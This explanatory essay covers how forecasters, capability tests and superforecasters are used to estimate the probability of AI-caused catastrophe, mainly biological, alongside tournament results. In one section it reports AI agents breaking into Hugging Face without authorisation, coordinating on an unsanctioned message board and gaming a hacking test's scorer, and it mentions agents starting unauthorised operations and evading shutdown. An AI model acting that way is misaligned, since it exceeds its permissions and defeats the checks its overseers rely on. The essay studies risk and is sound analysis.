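# Estimating the probability that an AI model with given capabilities causes a catastrophe, and what superforecasters can add

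## Capability tests, risk thresholds and superforecasters

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for abilities that could help someone do mass harm, and use the results to decide whether to release a model and under what restrictions. That decision also depends on how likely the ability is to lead to a catastrophe, which the tests don't measure. A catastrophe here means an event of mass harm, such as an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Analysts can't calculate its probability from past events alone, because models with these abilities are new and such events are rare. They therefore draw on specialists, formal models, more recently AI systems, and superforecasters, who are generalists with a top record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

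The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 279 questions on laboratory methods and on troubleshooting virology experiments. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which leave out explicitly hazardous material, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Even experts scored only 21.1% on the 107 questions that need no images. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 matched a group of top-performing virologists on the test by April 2025.

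The next step is to estimate how much more likely a mass-casualty epidemic has become. The Institute had already asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters a version of this question. They estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in 2028, first as things stood and then assuming that AI matched the best team of virologists on the VCT. The median expert's estimate was 0.3% in the first case and 1.5% in the second.

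### Two kinds of threshold

The VCT is a capability evaluation, a test of what an AI model can do. The term also covers trials in which people attempt a task with a model's help. Developers tie the results to capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a developer or regulator requires added safeguards or a halt. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model at that level until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework remains the foundation of its approach. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the wording leaves open whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them, a difference that would greatly change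 a risk estimate.

A risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability and size of harm that a company or society will tolerate. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

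AI developers mostly use capability thresholds. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the industry body the Frontier Model Forum, explains that developers lack the data and well-understood failure modes that aviation regulators have. Koessler and colleagues accept that this makes risk hard to estimate, but still want risk estimates to inform where capability thresholds are set. They object that developers mostly ask whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and neglect how likely it is to do so.

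Connecting a test result to a risk threshold usually requires an estimate of how much the capability adds to the annual probability of a defined harm. People could cause epidemics before language models existed, and that baseline risk, which the median expert put at 0.3% a year, would remain if the developer shut the model down. Subtracting it from the median forecast of 1.5% with the capability leaves an added risk of 1.2 percentage points. A nuclear regulator can skip this step because there can be no reactor accident without the plant. The subtraction assumes that the two imagined worlds differ in no relevant way except the capability. It also uses two group medians, so 1.2 points may not match any single expert's estimate of the difference.

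The forecast also has to state the period it covers. If the yearly risk is constant and the years are independent, 0.3% a year compounds to about 3% over a decade, and 1.5% to about 14%. It also has to set a minimum level of harm, so that forecasters answer the same question and the result can be used in a calculation. For example, raising the yearly probability of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people by 1.2 percentage points adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. A company or regulator can weigh that number against the benefits of release or the cost of a safeguard.

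### The Good Judgment Project

The case for putting such questions to superforecasters rests on a tournament about world politics. Before that tournament, in 2005, the psychologist Philip Tetlock had published an analysis of some 29,000 predictions by 284 subject-matter experts, who were overconfident and struggled to beat even simple statistical models. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues concede in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) that the study gave the experts little incentive to do their best, because there was no open competition and Tetlock had to promise them anonymity.

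IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, created the competition. According to *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015), the agency was responding to a National Academy of Sciences report that called for systematic tracking of analysts' accuracy. Between 2011 and 2015, it funded five university-based groups to forecast the same events, and each group could recruit people and combine their answers as it liked. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led at the University of Pennsylvania, won the competition.

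*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the experiments the Project ran during the contest's first two seasons. The 2,246 people who started Year 1 all had at least a bachelor's degree and had taken about two hours of psychological and political tests. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive training in probability, training in imagining scenarios, or no training. They also varied how people worked: some forecast alone, some forecast alone but saw the spread of other people's forecasts, some worked in teams, and others traded in a prediction market, where prices represent probabilities. Participants received $150 for the first season, regardless of accuracy. For Year 2, the researchers put the top 2%, 60 people, in five teams of twelve and called them superforecasters.

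IARPA chose the questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. Others concerned oil prices, leadership changes in Zimbabwe and clashes in the East China Sea. Over the two seasons, 199 questions closed. They were open for between 2 and 418 days, with an average of 102. Participants could revise their forecasts as often as they wished until a question closed.

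### Brier scores and calibration

IARPA ranked the groups by Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely can expect an average score of 0.16 by saying 80% and 0.20 by saying 100%.

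Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Suppose a forecaster says 80% on a hundred occasions. If 80 of the events happen, calibration is perfect and the average score is 0.16. If only 60 happen, the average rises to 0.28. Saying 60% each time would have given 0.24, so overconfidence added 0.04 to the average, which is the square of the gap between 80% and 60%.

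Well-calibrated forecasts can still be useless. Someone who forecasts the long-run frequency of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a wet day from a dry one. That forecaster lacks resolution, the skill of giving high probabilities to events that happen and low probabilities to events that do not. The Brier score equals calibration error minus resolution, plus a term for how variable the events are. Mellers and colleagues split the score this way and found that superforecasters beat other forecasters on both calibration and resolution, with much of their accuracy coming from resolution.

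The Project's forecasters as a whole were well calibrated, if a little overconfident. They did worst when they were most confident. When they called an outcome certain in the first fifth of the period a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time.

### How large the advantage was

The tournament's version of the Brier score adds up the squared gaps for every possible answer. On a yes-or-no question this doubles the figures above, so scores run from 0 to 2 and a permanent 50% earns 0.5. On that scale Mellers and colleagues report these averages for Year 2, for questions that stayed open at least a month:

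| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question as untrained people working alone were in the last week. On a yes-or-no question, a last-week score of 0.07 is equivalent to putting 81% on the correct answer, and a score of 0.26 is equivalent to putting 64% on it. Forecasters chose which questions to answer, which could distort these raw averages, but superforecasters also led by a wide margin when the researchers standardised the scores within each question.

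Tetlock and colleagues report that the Project beat the simple average of its own control group by 60% and the rival teams by 40%. These margins, the most quoted, are for the Project's best algorithm for combining many people's forecasts. They don't measure how much more accurate one superforecaster is than one ordinary participant, let alone than a specialist in the subject.

AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a claim that the Project did 25 or 30 percent better than a prediction market of intelligence analysts who had classified information. Both forecasts were pooled, so the margin could come from better forecasters or from better pooling. The result also may not apply to virologists judging a virology question, since the analysts were trading on world events.

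### What explained it

Tetlock and colleagues attribute gains of about 10% each to recruiting and keeping better forecasters, to training, and to teams and prediction markets. The largest gain, 35% over a plain average, came from better statistical methods of combining the forecasts. These percentages do not sum to the total gain because each has its own point of comparison.

The training took about 45 minutes, and its benefit lasted the season. It taught people to start with the base rate, which is how often an event occurred in a set of similar past cases (a reference class). It also taught them to average estimates from models, polls and expert panels, and to avoid overconfidence and looking only for confirming evidence. Team members shared articles and criticised one another's reasoning. The effects of training and teamwork both remained after the researchers accounted for how early and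 how often people forecast.

Superforecasters also worked much harder. They made an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in regular teams, and answered 95 questions each in Year 2, compared with 61. Across the wider pool of forecasters, Mellers, Stone and colleagues found that accuracy was correlated with cognitive ability, political knowledge, open-mindedness, time spent deliberating and frequent updating.

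Luck could also explain why superforecasters scored so well. Some of the top 2% of any large group after one season will have been lucky, so their scores should drift back towards the average in the next. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) reports that this did not happen, two years running. That is good evidence of skill, but weaker evidence that the skill was there from the start, because the Project gave these people a flattering title and excellent teammates when it selected them. In the paper's words, superforecasters were "partly discovered and partly created". An organisation that hires individual superforecasters and has them work alone may get only part of the accuracy measured in the tournament.

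### The questions behind the record

Superforecasters' track record covers events that resolve within about a year, many of which have precedents to count. Even on these questions, a good method can score badly. In September 2011, IARPA asked whether a lethal confrontation involving government forces would occur in the South or East China Sea by the end of December. The best forecasters started near 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without an incident. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. A single outcome cannot show that 20% was the wrong starting estimate, and it took a couple of hundred questions to establish that the method worked.

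Forecasts of AI catastrophe cannot be checked against such a supply of outcomes. Tim Harford wrote in the *Financial Times* in September 2026 that Tetlock's remedy for vague prophecy is an objective measure and a deadline, but that waiting for the deadline is unsatisfactory when the prediction is that everyone will die. AI forecasts with nearer deadlines can be checked, and some early ones were wrong. Most participants in the Institute's study, which included superforecasters, did not expect AI to match the top virologists on the VCT until after 2030, but it did so sooner.

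The epidemic estimates are much harder to check. If one forecaster says 0.3%, another says 1.5% and the year passes without an epidemic, their Brier scores in the simple form are 0.000009 and 0.000225. Both scores look nearly perfect, though the second estimate is five times the first. Even if the annual risk is 1.5% and stays constant, the average wait for the first such epidemic is 67 years.

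## Why a capability level does not fix a probability of harm

Because such epidemics are rare, forecasters must reason forwards from what a model can do. Safety engineers distinguish a hazard (a potential source of harm), an event and a consequence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) applies this scheme to weapons of mass destruction. For a biological weapon, the hazard is a model with the relevant abilities, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. A capability evaluation measures only the hazard. The same ability can help a medical researcher, and whether it leads to a release depends on people, laboratories and defences outside the model.

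According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the main gap in the evidence is how to get from demonstrated capabilities to risk estimates, and it is unclear whether current evaluations overstate or understate the risk.

### From a test score to an epidemic

The test may not measure the real task. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) examined what eight AI companies had published about their biological evaluations. Ho and Berg rate the VCT above two other common tests because its questions draw on practical knowledge that virologists seldom write down. In part of one of the other two, the model has to find errors that the test writers put into published laboratory protocols, although a real attacker could look up the correct version. Ho and Berg argue that a low score on such tests is good evidence that a model adds little risk,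 but that a high score is ambiguous because real laboratory work has complications that exam questions leave out.

Trials with human users come closer to the real task, but their results depend on which part of it they test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based biology tasks than novices with only the internet, whereas a trial in a physical laboratory found no significant uplift. Published results can also be hard to interpret. In one trial of its model Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set the danger level at five times the score of people using only the internet, which was 25%. As Ho and Berg point out, this puts the danger level at 125%, and Anthropic did not say whether a score could exceed 100%.

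The probability of harm also depends on who uses the model and what they want. Millions of people can use a popular chatbot, but only a small, unknown number would try to start an epidemic. Chan and colleagues expect the benefit to vary by type of attacker. Lone attackers mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, and organised groups can do more with the same help because they pool skills and equipment. Insiders can bypass a laboratory's checks. States gain least in relative terms, but a small gain could matter more in a programme that already has specialists and advanced facilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reports full agreement among developers only on measuring help to low-skilled attackers, so a model below the common threshold can still help a trained biologist.

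Developers can't easily count the attackers among their users. In September 2026, Anthropic published five cases of worrying biological research by scientists who used Claude (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). According to Wain-Hobson's *Anthropic Park 2*, the users in all five cases had tried to hide their identities and get around the model's safeguards. But the article also quotes the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz, who said it was impossible to determine whether the work was connected to a state weapons programme. He would also want to know the researchers' publication records, their funding and whether their country has an active programme.

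An attacker also has to complete steps that AI may do little to help with. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain from an intention and an idea to biological data, a live agent, laboratory testing and dispersal. Language models mostly help with information, which comes early in the chain. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* calls the move to physical work a "significant pinch point", because designs need repeated testing in the real world.

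A hard step limits how much help with other steps can raise the risk. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of producing a sound plan and a 1% chance of then completing the laboratory work. The chance of doing both is 0.2%. A model that guaranteed a sound plan would raise that to 1%, and better planning could not raise it further. But the limit itself can rise if models also make the laboratory work easier. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which a laboratory robot assembled DNA by following scripts that an OpenAI model had written.

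Defences can change the risk while the model stays the same. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* lists the layers of defence that the research organisation RAND recommends: restricting access, screening orders for precursors, detecting misuse, and deterrence and response. In autumn 2026, the United States imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. If the rules work, they lower the risk from every existing model. A model's safeguards can also fail after its release. The developers of Evo 2, a model that generates DNA sequences, excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data. Chan and colleagues report that other researchers trained it further on data from 110 such viruses and gave it a modest ability to identify variants that evade immunity.

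Finally, most conceivable pathogen releases would not kill 100,000 people. To kill that many, a pathogen would need to reproduce well in people and spread between them, and perhaps evade immunity or resist treatment. The death toll would also depend on how soon health authorities noticed the outbreak, whether drugs and vaccines were available, and whether people followed official advice.

### The same model in two worlds

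These factors multiply, so modest differences in each can produce a large difference in risk. The invented figures below compare two worlds in which attackers have the same model, with the same VCT score. In both, a serious group using the model has a 5% chance of completing the laboratory work and releasing a pathogen.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 2 | 4 |
| Chance of evading suppliers' checks and the police | 20% | 50% |
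| Chance of then making and releasing the pathogen | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that a release kills over 100,000 people | 5% | 10% |
| Resulting annual risk | 0.1% | 1% |

World B is ten times as dangerous as World A, though no row differs by more than a factor of 2.5. Well-informed people could easily disagree by that much about the number of attempts or the quality of policing. A better model might matter less than these differences. If a new release doubled the chance of success in the laboratory, the annual risk in World A would rise to 0.2%, which is still a fifth of the risk in World B with the old model.

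The median expert's forecast of 1.5% therefore included beliefs about attackers, screening and public health. Two forecasters could agree completely about the model and still give probabilities that differ severalfold. A change in a government's rules on DNA orders could also make their forecasts out of date. Superforecasters have more relevant practice with the table's rows on the number of attempts and the chance of arrest, which resemble the political questions in IARPA's tournament. Estimating the chance of success in the laboratory requires a virologist's knowledge.

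### Harm from a model's own actions

The table assumes a human attacker. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks in several steps with software tools, could also do harm that nobody asked for. In that case, the number of malicious users matters less than the model's tendencies (what it does when it has the opportunity) and its containment (the barriers and monitoring around it). A more capable agent can do more damage and can also get past stronger barriers.

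METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed agents inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. According to URIBurner's summary of that work, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, the main finding was that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small unauthorised operations, but could not make those operations robust against a determined shutdown. That conclusion depends as much on how well companies could respond as on what the agents could do.

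In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they coordinated the attack over several days on a shared message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, estimates that there were about 1,200 agents, each in a separate closed-off computing environment. Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat on the hacking test they were taking. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheats.

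At least one agent refused to join in. An online discussion of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, quotes that agent's reasoning that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets. If the agent that refused ran on the same model as the others, a difference in capability can't explain its refusal.

The intrusion is a precursor event, meaning that some of the conditions for a much worse outcome occurred together without causing it. It proves that a leading developer can have a model that is able to hack, does so without permission and is inadequately contained. Anyone who thought this combination nearly impossible should now think a catastrophe by that route more likely.

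The incident is much weaker evidence about how often a catastrophe will happen. The annual probability of a catastrophe is roughly the number of such incidents per year multiplied by the share that become catastrophes. One incident in a year is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a long-run rate anywhere from about one in 40 years to more than five a year. The involvement of 1,200 agents doesn't narrow this range much, because they exchanged messages and so were not independent trials.

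The share of incidents that would become catastrophes is even less certain. At one intrusion a year, the annual risk is 1% if one intrusion in 100 leads to catastrophe and 0.001% if one in 100,000 does. That share depends partly on whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists this among the questions METR wants investigators to answer, and reports that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI. The rate of incidents may also change after an incident, because a developer that finds the cause can fix it.

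This record does not show how likely AI agents acting alone are to cause biological harm. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* states that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project or obtaining materials for one.

### Why the data accumulate so slowly

No one is known to have used AI to cause an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths, so forecasters have no cases to count. The years without such an epidemic provide little information about the risk. The median expert's two estimates were 0.3% and 1.5% a year. The probability of ten years without such an epidemic is 0.997¹⁰, or 97%, at the lower risk and 0.985¹⁰, or 86%, at the higher one, so ten such years would do little to help forecasters distinguish between these two levels of risk.

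The ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures how far the evidence should move someone between the two estimates. Here it is 0.97 / 0.86, or about 1.13. Someone who began by thinking both estimates equally likely would, after ten quiet years, put 53% on the lower one. Each further year multiplies the ratio by 0.997 / 0.985, or about 1.012. To reach a ratio of 10, which would take the same person to 91%, the world would need about 190 event-free years:

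ln(10) / ln(0.997 / 0.985) ≈ 190

A single epidemic would be far more informative, since it is five times as likely in any given year under the higher estimate. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant for two centuries, but developers release more capable models every few months. Years without such an epidemic before AI matched top virologists provide very little evidence about the risk after it did.

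Attackers' ability to adapt makes past frequencies even less reliable. Unlike a flood, an attacker can seek out the weakest defence, such as the DNA supplier that checks orders least carefully. Suppose one of two suppliers catches every dangerous order and the other catches none. Orders placed at random would fail half the time, but an attacker who knew which supplier to use would always succeed. AI could make such adaptation easier. Chan and colleagues explain that screening has often relied on similarity to known dangerous sequences, so it may miss an AI-assisted design that keeps a harmful function but has a different sequence.

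The size of the damage is also hard to learn from experience because it is probably heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events may account for much of the total harm. Suppose that epidemics that kill ten times as many people are a tenth as likely. Epidemics that kill 100,000 to 1 million people, 1 million to 10 million, and 10 million to 100 million then contribute equally to expected deaths. A record that included only the smallest group would miss two-thirds of the expected deaths across the three.

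The earlier estimate of at least 1,200 added deaths a year counted every epidemic at the minimum of 100,000 deaths. With the heavy tail, the estimate rises to about 4,000 if no epidemic can kill more than 1 million people, and to about 9,500 if the limit is 100 million. Forecasters have almost no data for choosing that limit.

Capability tests supply data much faster, but models soon score near the maximum. A test then can't distinguish between those models, even if one is far more useful to an attacker. Ho and Berg found that AI systems mostly scored below human experts on the public biology tests in early 2023 and clearly above them by mid-2025. Of the three tests that companies used most, only the VCT still had room for much higher scores. Ho and Berg also found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models for biological risk.

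### The sceptical case and the replies

Some researchers conclude from this evidence that the fear of AI-assisted biological attacks exceeds what the science supports. Peppin and colleagues reviewed four studies of whether language models help people plan an attack. In the first, students with no scientific training obtained worrying information from chatbots, but the study had no comparison group using only the internet. RAND gave 45 people either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, and found no significant difference in the quality of their plans. OpenAI found no significant uplift among 100 participants, half of whom had doctorates in biology. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not publish enough detail to show whether it was statistically significant.

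The review gives two reasons to expect a small effect on risk. Much of the information was already online, and information alone does not give an attacker a laboratory, materials or practical skill. The review cites estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. Peppin and colleagues therefore concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk, and asked researchers to study the whole chain from intention to dispersal. They also wrote that it would be irresponsible to dismiss the possibility that AI adds to biological risk.

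The studies are good evidence against a very large effect from the models they tested, but they could easily have missed a smaller one. Suppose 20% of people succeed at a task without AI and 30% with it. A trial with 50 people in each group would detect that difference only about one time in five. Yet a 50% increase in the number of people who can complete a hard step could matter a great deal to a catastrophe forecast.

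The models have also changed. *How to solve AI biosecurity* notes that OpenAI, whose study the sceptical review cited, had concluded by April 2025 that its models were approaching its high-risk level. Anthropic introduced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Ho and Berg think this precaution was largely justified, although they found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. A company can reasonably take precautions against a risk it thinks unlikely, so neither OpenAI's conclusion nor Anthropic's protections show that the probability of an attack is high.

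Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, dispute the claim that practical skill is a strong barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also report that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. They argue that safety assessments that rely on the difficulty of acquiring practical skill create a false sense of security. But one successful bomb-maker is weak evidence about how often people fail, and chemistry may be a poor guide to virology. Their conversations with the models show that the advice was available but don't show that a novice could follow it.

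*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) provides more direct evidence from the records of the laboratory trial that found no significant uplift. In one task, participants had to choose DNA fragments and an assembly method before doing the physical work. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, only 29 used both the right fragments and the right method in their final attempt, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. The original analysis had suggested that 56 people reached the physical stage with the correct materials, which made the practical work look much harder than it may have been.

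Bad advice from the models was therefore part of the problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The 41% may overstate how well novices in general would do, since the people who chose correctly may also have been the most able. Even so, the trial's result may not hold for newer models.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what to assume when no good study exists. Peppin and colleagues want those who claim a serious risk to supply strong evidence, while Brent and McKelvey worry that weak tests will falsely reassure people. The lack of a study is not evidence of either low or high risk, because the study would be missing in both cases. A study that finds no effect justifies a lower estimate, but only to the extent that it would have detected a real effect, and only for models similar to those it tested.

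## What earlier forecasts of AI catastrophe found

Where trials and incident records are lacking, researchers have asked informed people how likely an AI catastrophe is. Individual answers cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks it is effectively zero. People in the field call such a number a "p(doom)". They often give one without stating a deadline or defining doom, so two people with different numbers may be answering different questions.

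In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute gave specialists and superforecasters the same precisely worded questions and several months to argue about them.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Williams, in a summary written with the Institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. A companion summary by Hadshar swaps the two numbers, but its table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, which is possible only if there were more than 80. The experts came from several fields, and about 30 specialized in AI.

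*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a four-stage forecasting tournament. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and the members debated and forecast again. Finally, participants read other teams' written arguments and could revise their forecasts once more. The tournament had 59 questions, and most participants spent dozens of hours on them.

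A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, or about 800 million people. Extinction meant a population below 5,000. An epidemic with 100,000 deaths, the subject of the Institute's later biosecurity study, would have to be 8,000 times as deadly to count as a catastrophe here. The median forecasts for harm caused by AI were:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
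| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was about six times the superforecasters', and their median for extinction was about eight times as high. The relative gap was widest for 2030. The experts' median for extinction by then was one in 5,000, which was 200 times the superforecasters' one in a million. Both groups' extinction forecasts for 2100 were at most a quarter of their catastrophe forecasts, so both expected most AI catastrophes to leave survivors.

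The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was about five times more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction. Scott Alexander suggested in his newsletter Astral Codex Ten in 2023 that this was because people in bunkers or on remote islands would survive a nuclear war, whereas an AI could hunt them down. The superforecasters' median probability of a catastrophe from engineered pathogens by 2100, with or without AI, was 0.8%. The Institute asked that question only in a separate survey afterwards, because its funders worried about spreading dangerous information.

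Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the usual tournament format is poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback is slow and good short-term stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The organisers therefore scored forecasts against actual outcomes only on questions that would resolve by 2030. For later dates they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict what other experts and superforecasters will say and earn more the closer they come. They also gave prizes for good written arguments.

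Reciprocal scoring rests on the idea that someone who expects other careful people to find the right answer does best by working it out too. But it also rewards knowing what one's peers think, whether or not they are right. People with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. In the top fifth of each group, the median probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among 16 superforecasters and 0.24% among five experts. Hadshar sees this as a possible reason to favour the lower numbers, but cautions that superforecasters were better only at predicting one another. Both groups predicted the experts' views about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. Five experts are also too few to support a strong conclusion.

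*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views, despite months of discussion and prizes for persuasion.

The two groups agreed more about how to allocate resources. The organisers asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the different threats. Both groups gave AI the largest share. A forecaster can think a risk is small and still think that society spends too little on it. In their final survey, the superforecasters put nuclear risk first only when they imagined allocating $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of the threats.

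### A search for questions that would change minds

In April and May 2023, the Institute tried again with 22 people it chose because they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven "concerned" participants, all domain experts. The concerned group came through referrals from the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and from the effective altruism community, which gives much attention to extinction risks. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

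The sceptics and the concerned group forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, in which the population stays below 1 million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Part of this small convergence had a cause outside the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had given AI risk more attention since the release of GPT-4.

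The main task was to find cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change the forecasts for 2100 as much as possible. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself without human help and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between their forecasts by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

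Part of the reason is arithmetical. Suppose that a concerned person says 25% and a sceptic says 1%, a gap of 24 points, and both think there is a 20% chance that METR will find the dangerous capabilities. If METR finds them, the two move to 41% and 3.4%. If it doesn't, they move to 21% and 0.4%. The gap is then either 37.6 points or 20.6, and the average, weighted by the 20% and 80% chances, is still 24:

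0.2 × 37.6 + 0.8 × 20.6 = 24

Consistent forecasters can't expect the answer to any question to move their forecast in a particular direction on average, or they would have moved it already. So when two people agree on the odds of each answer, they can't expect the question to narrow the gap between their forecasts. A useful crux therefore has to be a near-term question they disagree on, and in the 2022 tournament the experts and superforecasters often agreed about the near term.

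A crux that changes a forecast little on average can still change it a lot if the less likely answer turns up. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a question as informative as the better ones. A concerned participant who starts with a 25% probability of catastrophe would lower it to 6.2% after an answer that had a 20% chance, and would otherwise raise it to 29.7%.

The groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best questions were about alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems observed seeking power in harmful ways. Theoretical arguments seldom persuaded the sceptics, who said that real demonstrations would. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is closer to such a demonstration than anything available in 2023, although it did not show that the AI agents involved could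 avoid shutdown.

### Explanations for the gap

One possibility is that the participants hadn't engaged properly with the subject. Alexander thought that many people in the 2022 tournament had never seen the arguments that AI could cause human extinction, and that a couple of months was too short to absorb them while also working on dozens of other questions. He quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried about AI than most. McCluskey didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning among the people he dealt with, and found that many superforecasters thought recent progress in AI was hype.

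The 2023 project is moderate evidence against this explanation. Its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on one subject, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. However, the Institute had recruited people who disagreed strongly, so anyone already persuaded by the arguments would not have qualified as a sceptic. We therefore can't tell from the project how a typical superforecaster would respond to 80 hours of study.

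Knowledge of the field may affect specialists' views too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worry, but those who already worry are also more likely to read the research.

Different expectations about the arrival of advanced AI explain some of the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. After the 2022 tournament, the Institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', compared with about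 nine times before. Assuming AGI may have raised the forecasts by less than these figures suggest, because the new question was not explicitly limited to extinction caused by AI.

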